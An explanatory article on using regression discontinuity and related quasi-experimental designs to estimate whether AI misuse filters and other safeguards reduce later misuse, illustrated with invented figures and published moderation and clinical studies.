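# Quasi-experimental methods for evaluating AI safety measures without randomisation

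## Why study safety measures without randomising them?

A quasi-experiment estimates the causal effect of a measure that the researcher did not assign at random. Social scientists use quasi-experiments to study laws, school rules and welfare programmes, where a government has already decided who is affected. The situation in AI is similar, because developers, platforms and governments usually apply safety measures to everyone at once, or only where they expect trouble. These measures, also called safeguards, include misuse filters, training rules, audits, access limits and anything else meant to reduce harm from AI systems. A researcher who wants to know whether a safeguard worked can look for a natural experiment, meaning a rule, event or accident that brought the safeguard to some cases and not to others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The two most common designs are regression discontinuity,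 which compares cases just above a score cutoff with cases just below it, and difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

### A filter and its score

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant behind a filter that checks each request. When the filter rates a request as dangerous, it blocks the request and shows the user a warning. To test whether this reduces later misuse, someone first has to define later misuse, for instance as another dangerous request from the same user within thirty days. Later misuse is the outcome, and the treatment is whatever is being tested for its effect, here the block together with the warning.

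A filter of this kind usually relies on a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Most classifiers compute a score before assigning a class. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes a classifier that Facebook used to enforce its rules on violence and incitement. It gave every comment a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for comments that were more likely to break the rules. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cutoff, and it deleted those above a higher cutoff and warned the commenters. The score is a prediction from the text, so a novelist and a would-be attacker who type similar sentences can get similar scores.

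### What nobody can observe

Each user of the assistant has two possible futures, one after a block and one without it. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook on machine learning, write these potential outcomes as $Y_1(i)$ and $Y_0(i)$ for individual $i$. If $T(i)$ is 1 for a treated individual and 0 otherwise, the data contain only

$$Y(i) = T(i)\,Y_1(i) + (1 - T(i))\,Y_0(i).$$

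For a blocked user, the logs contain $Y_1(i)$ but never the counterfactual $Y_0(i)$, which is what the same user would have done if the request had gone through. Nobody can compute the effect for a single person, so researchers try to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean of $Y_1$ minus the mean of $Y_0$, with both means taken over everyone.

Simply comparing the users whom the filter blocked with those it did not can be very misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the example, 10,000 people use the assistant. Some are determined to misuse it, but most are merely curious. A block cuts later misuse by a fifth among both the determined and the curious users.

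| | Determined users | Curious users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Later misuse without a block | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Later misuse after a block | 40% | 4% | 11.2% |
| Number whom the filter blocks | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |

The average treatment effect of blocking is a 2.8 percentage point fall in misuse. Yet 620 of the 2,000 blocked users (31%) go on to misuse the system, compared with 625 of the 8,000 others (7.81%). Anyone comparing these rates in the logs would conclude that blocking people roughly quadruples misuse.

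The gap of 23.19 points splits exactly into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid T{=}1] - E[Y \mid T{=}0] = \big(E[Y_1 \mid T{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid T{=}1]\big) + \big(E[Y_0 \mid T{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid T{=}0]\big).$$

The left-hand bracket is the real effect on the users whom the filter blocked, a fall of 7.75 points. This is larger than 2.8 because most of these users are determined, and determined users' misuse can fall further. The right-hand bracket is the difference that would exist between the two groups even if the filter had blocked nobody. At plus 30.94 points, it is much larger than the effect. This difference is due to confounding. Intent raises both the chance of a block and the chance of later misuse, so the association between blocks and later misuse is not the effect of blocks on misuse. Confounding is especially hard to avoid with safeguards, since a good filter blocks the people who were going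 to misuse the system anyway.

In the table, the analyst could recover the true effect by comparing determined users only with each other, and curious users only with each other. But the company does not see intent. It sees account age, past requests and perhaps payment details, and any differences in intent that these don't capture still bias the estimate. Hardt and Recht add that controlling for more variables can do harm. If the warning works partly by making people log in less, holding constant how often they log in after the warning removes some of the effect under study.

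### What a coin toss achieves

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment. If the company tossed a coin for each of the 10,000 users, determined and curious people would be split about equally between the two groups, as would people who differ in ways nobody recorded. About 560 of the 5,000 blocked users would later misuse the assistant, compared with about 700 of the 5,000 others. The difference of 2.8 percentage points would estimate the average treatment effect without a model of intent. The estimate would still contain chance error, which shrinks as the groups grow.

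Trials in AI research have mostly tested whether access to an AI system makes people better at some task, rather than whether a safety measure works. Researchers call this improvement "uplift", and it matters for safety when the task is, for example, a step towards a biological weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, sets out 33 guidelines for such trials. It recommends that researchers register their plan before collecting data, work out in advance how many participants they need, and report the size of an effect with its uncertainty. For a new causal claim, it sets the threshold at a p-value below 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the treatment had no effect.) The guidelines also call for a fixed version of the model, logs of who used the AI, and a main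 analysis that compares the groups as assigned, whatever the participants then did.

Most of this also applies to safeguards, although the paper is about how AI access affects people. The paper presents its framework as a starting point that still needs review and pilot tests. When a trial is infeasible, Guideline 25 recommends using the strongest available quasi-experimental design and discussing its assumptions. How to carry out such a design is outside the paper's scope.

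Some researchers who run these studies don't want them to resemble drug trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that outcome measures should help researchers understand how AI changes people's behaviour, and that a single yes-or-no test of uplift is the wrong goal. In that laboratory, volunteers lost their way when the AI invented details of the equipment, which a pass rate alone would not reveal. The argument seems right for a small study of complicated work. It is weaker for the filter, because the company has many users and needs a single estimate of the effect's size and direction before deciding whether to keep warning people.

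### Why companies rarely toss the coin

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why platforms hesitate to randomise moderation. Some harmful content would stay up where readers who never agreed to take part could see it, and malicious users could exploit the experiment by posting where nobody moderates. With the chat assistant, an attacker who can open twenty accounts will soon find one without the filter and move all their work there. This is a security hole, and it also biases the measurement, because attackers gather in the unprotected group and make the filter look more effective than it is.

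Both objections are to withdrawing protection. They are much weaker when the company wants to test a measure in addition to its existing ones, or has to introduce a measure in stages anyway and could randomise the order.

Randomised trials also need very large samples when the outcome is rare. The invented example has a misuse rate of 14%, and by the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 3,700 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 0.005 threshold. Serious misuse is far rarer. If one user in 10,000 attempted it and the filter again cut the rate by a fifth, the trial would need about six million users in each group. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by experimenters at universities and technology companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also lists rare outcomes among the limits of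 live experiments. A quasi-experiment needs large samples for rare outcomes too, but it can draw on years of logs from a safeguard that is already running.

For safeguards applied in training, the sample size is the number of models trained. The largest training runs are few and very expensive, so no developer will train forty frontier models and apply a new training rule to a random twenty of them. With only one model trained under the rule and one without it, the rule's effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the two runs. Developers can afford to randomise across small models, but they must then assume that the result carries over to large ones.

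Another problem for randomised experiments is interference, also called spillover, where the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. Shirani and Bayati (2024), in *Causal message-passing for experiments with unknown and general network interference*, point out that randomised experiments rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which among other things rules out interference. Users of an assistant can easily violate this assumption. For example, someone in the unfiltered group might find a wording that works and post it on a forum, where people in the filtered group copy it. Both groups then misuse the system more than they otherwise would, and the difference between them no longer measures the effect of filtering everyone. Models can also interfere with each other, for instance when one model's output ends up in another's training data.

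*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes a related problem in uplift trials, where participants in the group without AI can open a commercial chatbot in the evening or get help from someone in the other group. The standard remedy for such leakage is to randomise whole groups that have little contact with each other. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend this where an algorithm works at the level of a school, hospital or service centre. However, it leaves fewer independent units, and an organisation that consists of a single group has nothing to randomise.

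When a partner organisation refuses to randomise, researchers often just compare outcomes before and after the system's launch. Wilder and Zhou use a hypothetical series to show why this misleads. Outcomes in the series were already improving before the launch. The average afterwards is higher than before but lower than the earlier trend predicted, so the comparison makes the system look beneficial when it actually did harm.

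### Where randomising is feasible, and better

Trials are still worth running where they are feasible. If the question is how a system responds to a given input, an experiment is easy and there is no good reason to use a quasi-experiment instead. The developer runs a fixed set of test prompts with the filter on and again with it off. Unlike a person, a prompt can go through both conditions, so the developer can observe both potential outcomes and has no confounding to remove. Where the model's answers vary, this requires repeated runs. Chou and colleagues describe a version for live traffic called shadow evaluation, in which the current model and its proposed successor answer the same real inputs. Users see only the current model's answer, and analysts compare the pairs for quality, safety and cost.

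Experiments on people are also feasible when the treatment is mild or the setting is artificial. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* reports a study that randomly assigned 4,081 people to see one of seven messages, or none, before scrolling through an imitation of Facebook's newsfeed. Because the newsfeed was an imitation, nobody outside the study could be harmed. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* describes an experiment on a real platform, Reddit, in which Matias and colleagues added a reminder of the rules to randomly chosen posts in the science forum. New users were 70% more likely to comment on those posts.

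The closest case to the filter is a Japanese trial reported in *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025). It took place on Pigg Party, a service where mostly young players chat through avatars. From February to June 2022, a classifier rated players' risk of committing or suffering violations linked to sexual grooming. All players had been randomly divided into two groups. Each day the system selected up to 200 of the riskiest players in each group, and only those in the intervention group received a warning. About 12,800 players in each group were selected at least once. Over twelve weeks, the warnings reduced both violations and victimisation among women but had limited effect among men.

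So a platform can randomise even a safeguard that targets high-risk users, though the conditions here were favourable. The treatment was a message that blocked nothing, the moderators did not yet know of any rule the players had broken, and they kept enforcing the rules as before. Interference is still a concern because players from both groups chatted with each other. If a warned player stops pestering an unwarned one, the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

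### The blocked reply and what the user does next

The filter has two kinds of effect. The direct one is that dangerous requests get no answer. Testers can measure this well with fixed prompts, by counting how many dangerous requests the filter blocks and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that people usually judge automated moderation by such error rates.

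The later effect is on what the user does afterwards, and even its direction is uncertain. A warned user may give up. Another may feel unfairly treated and misuse the system more, a possibility the same paper raises for deleted comments. A third may learn which words trigger the filter and rephrase, or switch to a competitor's model. Rephrasing and switching can both look exactly like deterrence in the company's logs, so a fall in detected misuse is weaker evidence than it appears, under any study design.

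A filter could therefore have an excellent direct effect and a bad later one. Test prompts cannot reveal the later effect because they do not show how users react to a refusal, and a session on an imitation newsfeed gives people little time to change their habits. The effect appears among real users over weeks. Quasi-experiments are most needed to study it when a safeguard blocks serious harm, because a company then has the strongest reasons not to leave a random half of its users unfiltered.

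## How does a score cutoff reveal the effect of a safeguard?

A filter that blocks every request scoring above 0.80 will block one that scores 0.801 and allow one that scores 0.799, though the people who typed them probably had much the same intentions. Regression discontinuity relies on this similarity. If later behaviour differs abruptly between the two sides of the cutoff, the analyst attributes the difference to the block. The score that determines which requests are blocked is called the running variable.

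*Waiting for Life to Arrive*, Cook's history of the regression discontinuity design, credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with inventing it in 1958. Campbell and Donald Thistlethwaite published it in 1960, in a study of American students who had earned public recognition for their scores in a scholarship competition. Students who win such an award are abler than the rest, so their later success is weak evidence of the award's effect. Comparing students who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed gives better evidence, because they are much more alike. Researchers overlooked the design at first, but economists now use it widely, according to Cattaneo and Titiunik's 2021 review of the methods, *Regression Discontinuity Designs*.

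One study in their review, by Ludwig and Miller, concerns Head Start, a federal programme for poor children. In 1965 the US government helped counties apply for Head Start money if their poverty rate was above that of the 300th poorest county, which was 59.1984%. Ludwig and Miller compared counties just above this rate with counties just below it to estimate how the help affected child mortality.

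### The jump at the cutoff

Suppose the chat service picks one request from each user, say the first in March. It records the request's score, whether it blocked the request and warned the user, and how many flagged requests the user sent over the next thirty days. If the service blocks every request from 0.80 upwards and none below, the design is sharp, which means that crossing the cutoff settles the treatment. With $X$ for the score, $c$ for the cutoff and $Y$ for the number of later flagged requests, the effect at the cutoff is

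$$\tau_{\text{sharp}} = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x].$$

The first limit is the average outcome as the score falls towards 0.80 from above, and the second is the average as it rises towards 0.80 from below. The logs contain only $Y_1$, the outcome with a block, above the cutoff and only $Y_0$, the outcome without one, below it. The analyst never sees both outcomes at the same score, so they follow each average to the cutoff from its own side and measure the gap there.

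A working filter is unlikely to be so strict. Human reviewers may block some requests that score under 0.80, and some trusted customers may have an exemption above it. The design is then fuzzy, because crossing the cutoff only changes the probability of a block. With $D$ equal to 1 for users whom the service blocked and 0 for the others, the formula becomes

$$\tau_{\text{fuzzy}} = \frac{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]}{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[D \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[D \mid X = x]},$$

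which is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in the probability of treatment.

To put invented numbers on it, let later flagged requests average 0.50 per user just below the cutoff and 0.38 just above. The chance of a block is 10% just below and 90% just above. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.38 - 0.50}{0.90 - 0.10} = \frac{-0.12}{0.80} = -0.15.$$

So a block with its warning prevents about fifteen later flagged requests for every hundred users it changes the outcome for, where "changes" has a particular meaning. Near the cutoff there are people whom the service would block on either side (perhaps a reviewer already has an eye on them), people whom it would block on neither side, and people whom it blocks only if their score reaches 0.80. Statisticians call them always-takers, never-takers and compliers, terms that come from trials in which patients could refuse a drug. The averages in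 the example could arise like this:

| Users near the cutoff | Share | Later flagged requests, just below | Later flagged requests, just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Never-takers | 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Compliers | 80% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| All | 100% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Only the compliers' treatment changes at the cutoff, so the whole jump of 0.12 comes from them. They are 80% of the users, so their average change is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15, a fall from 0.45 to 0.30.

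Comparing blocked with unblocked users near the cutoff, instead of using the formula, would give a misleading estimate. If equal numbers of users lie on each side, the blocked and unblocked users in this table both average 0.44 later flagged requests. The block would seem to do nothing because the always-takers, who misuse the service most, are all in the blocked group. Staying close to the cutoff doesn't remove this confounding unless we compare users by side of the cutoff rather than by whether they were blocked.

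The undivided jump of −0.12 is also worth reporting. It is the effect of crossing the cutoff, whatever the service then did, and Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023) call it the intention-to-treat effect in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*. Their example is a Colombian programme that paid university tuition for poor students with high exam results. Among 23,132 students whose results were good enough, about 67% were poor enough to be eligible, but only 40% received the money. The undivided jump measures the effect of the eligibility rule, while the ratio measures the effect of the money on those who took it. For the chat service, the −0.12 is the effect of the filter together with its reviewers and exemptions, and the −0.15 is the effect of the block.

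### Fitting the two lines

Few users score exactly 0.80, so the analyst has to estimate the two limits from users some distance away. The usual method is local linear regression. The analyst keeps only the users whose scores lie within a distance $h$ of the cutoff, called the bandwidth, and fits one straight line above the cutoff and another below it. For the upper side, this means choosing the height $a$ and the slope $b$ that minimise

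$$\sum_{i:\,X_i \ge c} K\!\left(\frac{X_i - c}{h}\right)\big(Y_i - a - b\,(X_i - c)\big)^2.$$

The formula measures scores from the cutoff, so $a$ is the height of the line at 0.80. The analyst fits a line on the lower side in the same way, and the estimated jump is the difference between the two heights. In a fuzzy design, the analyst repeats the procedure with $D$ in place of $Y$, then divides the jump in $Y$ by the jump in $D$.

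The kernel $K$ sets how much each user counts. The triangular kernel is $K(u) = 1 - |u|$ for $|u| \le 1$ and zero beyond, so the weight falls in a straight line from the cutoff to the edge of the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 0.05, a request that scores 0.81 has a weight of 0.8, one that scores 0.84 has a weight of 0.2, and one that scores 0.86 has none. The triangular kernel with straight-line fits is the default in the software that *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (2023) uses. Choosing among the common bell-like or triangular shapes typically makes little difference, according to *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022).

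Thistlethwaite and Campbell fitted straight lines to all their data. Others later tried high-order polynomials, which can follow a curved relationship across the whole range of scores. But these polynomials are unreliable at the ends of the data, and this design estimates the effect at the cutoff, where the data on each side end. For this reason, *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) also recommends straight lines.

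The bandwidth matters far more than the kernel. A wide bandwidth includes more users, which reduces chance error, but the true relationship between score and misuse may curve over the wider range of scores, and a straight line fitted to a curve gives the wrong estimate at the cutoff. This error is bias, and adding users at the same bandwidth does not remove it. As a rule of thumb for straight-line fits, halving the bandwidth cuts the bias to about a quarter and doubles the variance.

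Suppose that at a bandwidth of 0.10 the estimated jump has a bias of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.02. At 0.05 the bias falls to 0.005, but the standard error rises to about 0.028. At 0.20 the standard error falls to 0.014, but the bias reaches 0.08, two thirds of the jump in the example. The estimate at 0.20 would therefore be the most precise of the three and the furthest from the truth. The average squared error, which combines bias and variance, is lowest at a bandwidth of about 0.076.

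Nobody knows the bias beforehand, so software estimates the curvature from the data and picks the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend such a procedure partly because it takes the choice away from researchers, who might otherwise try bandwidths until one gave the result they wanted. The chosen bandwidth still leaves some bias, which the ordinary confidence interval does not account for. By their rough calculation, an interval that should contain the true effect 95% of the time does so only about 80% of the time. They favour robust bias correction, which subtracts an estimate of the bias and widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

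Analysts also plot the average outcome in narrow bands of the score, where a jump that matters is often visible. The plot should not replace the calculation, because in an experiment that Cattaneo and Titiunik cite, people drew different conclusions from the same underlying model when the researchers changed the plot's settings.

Fuzzy designs are also weak when the cutoff barely changes the chance of treatment. In the example, the denominator is 0.80, so an error of 0.02 hardly matters. If reviewers overruled the filter so often that the chance of a block rose by only 0.04, the same error could shrink the estimate by a third or double it. For this reason, CLEAR's *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024), which sets out how a US Department of Labor clearinghouse rates studies, requires the jump in treatment to be at least four times its standard error or to pass an equivalent test.

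### Continuity

The main assumption is that the averages of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ both change continuously with the score at the cutoff. For example, if the service had blocked nobody, average misuse would not have jumped at 0.80. Users who score 0.90 can still be far more dangerous than users who score 0.70, and misuse can climb steeply between those scores, as long as nothing other than the block makes it jump at 0.80. The method also needs enough users near 0.80, and a very confident classifier may leave too few because it gives most requests a score close to 0 or 1.

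An ordinary engineering decision can break continuity. For example, a safety team might add a rule that raises the score of any request that names a listed toxin to at least 0.80, the cutoff. A request about the toxin that would have scored 0.60 now lands on the cutoff, and no such requests remain just below it. Requests on the two sides then differ in subject and very likely in intent, so later misuse would differ between them even without a block. Users who learn to word their requests to score 0.79 cause a similar break, called sorting.

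Analysts can only test continuity indirectly, because the logs in a sharp design have no $Y_0$ above the cutoff. One way is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on something the block cannot have changed, such as the age of the account or the number of flagged requests in February. Ludwig and Miller did this with causes of death that Head Start could not have affected and found no detectable jump. Analysts can also look for jumps at scores where the treatment does not change, such as 0.70 and 0.90. CLEAR treats unexplained jumps elsewhere in the plotted outcome as evidence against the design if they exceed twice the standard error of the main estimate.

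People sometimes read too much into a clean placebo test. With the toxin rule, account age might well be the same on both sides of the cutoff even though intent differs. The service would do better to ask its engineers how the score is calculated, because they would know about the rule.

### What else happens at 0.80

If crossing the cutoff triggers a second action, the jump in the outcome is the combined effect of both. CLEAR does not accept a study as a regression discontinuity if the same cutoff also assigns people to another intervention. This is a serious risk with AI systems, because a company that has built a classifier will probably use its score for several purposes. At 0.80 the chat service might also send the user to a weaker model, limit the number of requests per hour, or put the account under closer watch.

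Closer monitoring is the worst of these for the estimate because it changes how much misuse the service detects. Suppose the service normally detects half of all dangerous requests, but three quarters of those from monitored accounts. A block that cut actual misuse by a third would then leave the number of flagged requests unchanged. To avoid this, the service has to measure the outcome the same way for everyone, for instance by running one detector over the later requests of all users on both sides of the cutoff.

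In the example, the block and the warning always occur together, so no analysis of this cutoff can separate their effects. To test whether the warning alone is enough, a service could start warning at 0.70 and blocking at 0.80, so that each action has its own cutoff.

Fuzzy designs need a stricter version of the same condition, called the exclusion restriction. Crossing the cutoff may affect the outcome only by changing whether the user receives the treatment. Cattaneo and Titiunik give the example of people who change their behaviour merely because they learn that they were assigned to a treatment. Suppose the exempt customers, who are never blocked, still receive a notice when a request scores 0.80 or more, and that the notice lowers their later flagged requests by 0.20 per customer. They are 10% of the users, so they account for 0.02 of the jump of 0.12. The true effect of a block on the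 compliers is then −0.10 / 0.80, or −0.125, but the formula gives −0.12 / 0.80, or −0.15.

### Users who affect each other

Like a randomised trial, the comparison assumes that there is no interference between users. This can fail near a cutoff. For example, someone whose request is blocked at a score of 0.81 might open a second account and try a milder wording that scores 0.78. Average misuse then falls above the cutoff and rises below it, so the block appears to prevent misuse that it only moved. Linking accounts by payment details or device would help with careless users, but probably not with careful ones.

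Interference can also hide a real effect, because the jump shrinks if word of the warning makes users on both sides more cautious.

### Blocks that become less likely above the cutoff

Interpreting the fuzzy formula also requires monotonicity, the assumption that crossing the cutoff never makes treatment less likely for anyone. People who violate it are called defiers. The procedure around a filter may produce defiers, even though a higher score is a reason to block. Suppose a member of staff reads every request scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 and blocks the dangerous ones, while from 0.80 the filter acts alone and lets verified security firms through. A verified firm whose request the reviewer would have blocked at 0.79 then gets an answer at 0.81.

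A few defiers can do a lot of damage to the estimate. Let 85% of users near the cutoff receive a block only above it and 5% only below it, with another 5% blocked on both sides and 5% on neither. The logs would still show a 10% chance of a block below and 90% above, so nothing looks wrong. If a block lowers later flagged requests by 0.15 among the 85% and by 0.75 among the defiers, the jump in the outcome is

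$$0.85 \times (-0.15) - 0.05 \times (-0.75) = -0.09,$$

and dividing by 0.80 gives about −0.11. That is a smaller reduction than the block really achieves in either group. With large enough differences between the groups, the sign could come out wrong.

Here, too, the main remedy is to know the procedure. Defiers are unlikely if the same reviewers and exemptions apply on both sides of the cutoff.

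### An estimate for one score

Even when every assumption holds, the −0.15 is the average effect for compliers whose request scored 0.80. It does not cover the always-takers, who misuse the service most in the example, or users whose requests score 0.99, who are often the main concern in safety work. A warning may deter a curious user at 0.80 but not someone with a plan, or the reverse, and data from around the cutoff are not enough to tell which. Since only users near the cutoff contribute, the design also needs more users than a randomised trial for the same precision.

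The limit matters less if the service is deciding whether to move the cutoff slightly. Lowering it to 0.79 would extend blocking to the kind of user the estimate applies to, but a cutoff of 0.50 would also affect many novelists and chemistry students, about whom the estimate provides very little information.

Researchers have several ways to extend the result to other scores, each of which needs a further assumption. One that might suit AI services uses two cutoffs. Suppose the service blocks teenagers from 0.60 and adults from 0.80. Between those scores, it blocks only teenagers. Below 0.60 it blocks neither group, so the analyst can measure how much the groups differ without any blocks. If that difference is the same at every score, subtracting it from the difference at 0.70 leaves the effect of a block on teenagers who score 0.70. The difference may vary with the score, but the analyst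 can check whether it is constant below 0.60. Cattaneo and Titiunik describe this kind of extrapolation, among others.

### Ratings from 1 to 5

The method works best with a score that can take many values, but many AI safeguards rely on a language model that reads a conversation and gives it a whole number. At Anthropic, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024, *Clio*) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5, with 5 for those most likely to show concerning behaviour. They used the scores to find mistakes in the company's safety classifiers, not to decide whom to block. Across groups of similar conversations, the average score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share that the classifiers flagged.

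If a service blocked users at ratings of 4 and above, the nearest unblocked conversations would be those rated 3, but conversations rated 4 would be worse if the model followed its instructions. Suppose later flagged requests average 0.20 per user at a rating of 1, 0.30 at 2 and 0.40 at 3, all without a block, and 0.42 at 4 with a block. Comparing 3 with 4 directly suggests that blocking does slight harm. A straight line through the first three points predicts 0.50 at 4 without a block, so the estimated effect is −0.08. If misuse rises faster among the worst conversations and would have reached 0.60 without a block, the effect is −0.18. Because the service blocked everyone with a 4, its data can't show which estimate is right.

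Cattaneo and Titiunik explain that with a coarse score, the effective number of observations for fitting the lines is the number of distinct values. A million conversations rated from 1 to 5 therefore provide only five observations, and adding more conversations would not help. CLEAR normally expects at least four distinct values on each side of the cutoff, which is impossible on a five-point scale. A ten-point scale could meet this standard if the cutoff were near the middle.

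An alternative, local randomisation, assumes that within a small window around the cutoff, treatment is as good as random and the score has no bearing on the outcome. The analyst then compares the average outcomes on the two sides. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* demonstrates this with elections to the US Senate, using 16 Democratic defeats and 25 victories within 0.77 percentage points of a tie. It estimates that winning raised the party's vote share in a later election by 10.2 points, compared with 7.4 points from local linear regression, and interprets both results as showing an advantage. The assumption is believable for elections decided by a few thousand votes. Local randomisation could also in principle be used with coarse scores, because it doesn't require fitting a line through the points. But it would require conversations rated 3 and 4 to carry the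 same risk, in which case the rating would be of little use.

A better solution is for the service to store and act on a finer score. Language models compute a probability for each possible rating before they give one, so the service could average the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, to get a number such as 3.62, and set its cutoff on that. The service must use this number to decide the treatment, because calculating it afterwards for decisions based on something else does not create a cutoff. Rounding causes a milder version of the same problem. If the cutoff is 0.80 and the logs keep two decimals, a request that scored 0.796 and got an answer appears as 0.80, on the wrong side of the cutoff.

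### Classifiers that the company retrains

Companies retrain their classifiers, so a request that scored 0.78 in March may score 0.83 in June. They also move their cutoffs, for instance when reviewers have too much work. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for clinics, where a model predicts each patient's risk and patients above a threshold receive extra care. The clinic updates the model with data from earlier patients, so treating one patient can change a later patient's score and, as a result, that patient's treatment. This is a form of interference, which standard regression discontinuity assumes does not occur.

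Their solution is to calculate counterfactual risks, the scores that each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold so far. Patients with similar sets of scores are comparable even if they came at different times and received different care. For example, a patient with a 12% risk gets the extra care while the threshold is 10%, but not after it rises to 15%. Updates can even help, because they produce treated and untreated patients with the same risk.

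To make the estimate, the analyst first uses a statistical procedure to condense the whole set of scores into a few. A regression then relates outcomes to these condensed scores, separately for treated and untreated patients, and predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Finally, the analyst averages the difference between the two predictions, giving most weight to patients whose score under the current model is close to the score of interest.

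The argument requires two assumptions. First, average potential outcomes must change continuously with the whole set of scores, which extends the ordinary continuity assumption. Second, it must be possible to work out the scores patients would have had if they had arrived in a different order. This is straightforward as long as no single patient has much influence on the model.

So far the evidence comes from simulations. In one, a clinic could refer only 30% of patients to a prevention programme. It started with a threshold of 10% risk and, after the first 400 patients, adjusted the threshold every 100 patients until it settled at about 18%. With 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true figure of 24.7. The method was less accurate when the clinic recalibrated the model itself. It estimated an effect of 13.2 points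 when the true effect was 9.0, although the confidence interval included the true value. Over 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method had less bias and lower squared error than four alternatives. None of the four was an ordinary regression discontinuity that ignored the updates, so the results do not show how much accuracy a simpler analysis would lose.

The simpler analysis may be good enough for a large chat service that retrains every few months. Within one version, the classifier and the cutoff are fixed before any request arrives, and a single user among millions hardly affects the next version. The analyst could estimate the jump for each version and average the results. The full method is more useful when updates are so frequent that each version scores only a few requests near the cutoff. In either case, the service should count later flagged requests with one frozen detector,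 or a change in the detector will look like a change in behaviour.

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise clinics to wait before the first update, limit how often they update, and pull each new version of the model towards the previous one, so that the model does not fit noise. A safety team facing a new attack may be unable to follow that advice. The method also assumes that nobody can manipulate the score and that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Both assumptions are less likely to hold for people trying to get past a filter than for people having their cholesterol checked.

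It also requires a company to keep old versions of the classifier and old requests, because calculating the full set of scores means running old versions on new requests and new versions on old requests. A service that deletes conversations after thirty days for privacy reasons can run old versions on new requests but not new versions on deleted requests, so it would have to fall back on separate estimates for each version.

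## What have studies of real cutoffs found?

The published study closest to the chat service's problem is Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' analysis of Facebook's violence and incitement classifier. They analysed 412 million public comments that 1.3 million adult American users wrote in English between June and August 2022. The data are four years old and concern people writing to each other rather than to a chatbot. But the study measures whether people misbehave less after an automatic system has acted against them, which the chat service would also want to know.

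### Facebook's two cutoffs

At the lower cutoff, Facebook hid comments, but readers could still see them by changing their settings to show all comments. At the higher cutoff, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the commenter, who also lost the right to post for a day if they had recently broken the rules. The design is fuzzy because user reports could bring down a comment below a cutoff, and other systems exempted some comments above it.

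Horta Ribeiro and colleagues started from each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff. They then counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted, which they call interventions, and how much the user posted overall. They also analysed threads, starting from each thread's first comment near a cutoff.

| Effect of deletion | Average just below the cutoff | Estimated change | 95% interval |
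|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, interventions in 7 days | 0.23 | −0.117 | −0.151 to −0.084 |
| First-time offenders, comments and posts in 7 days | 13 | −4.55 | −6.00 to −3.11 |
| Short threads, later interventions | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
| Short threads, later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |

So deletion roughly halved later interventions among first-time offenders, partly because they posted less. Someone who writes 35% fewer comments but breaks the rules at the same rate per comment will have about 35% fewer interventions, a fall of 0.08. That is around two thirds of the 0.117 fall, so posting less could explain much of the improvement in the first week.

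The later weeks look more like deterrence. Over 28 days, deletion lowered interventions by 0.192 per user, while the fall in posting shrank to about two comments and was no longer significant. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred users from breaking the rules but not from commenting. This is probably right, though the 28-day estimate for posting is imprecise (from ten fewer comments to six more) and comes from 60,175 users instead of 162,149. Among repeat offenders, deletion cut interventions by 0.107 in 7 days and 0.277 in 28, not counting the day of suspension. The 21-day estimate for this smaller group was not significant.

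In threads with 20 or fewer comments before the one near the cutoff, deleting that comment prevented 0.88 interventions per thread among people other than its author. Presumably some of them would have replied to it with similar comments. Longer threads showed no significant effect, but the interval runs from 3.0 fewer interventions to 7.6 more, which easily includes the effect found in short threads. Deletion may do less in a long thread, where any one comment gets less attention, but these data can't establish that.

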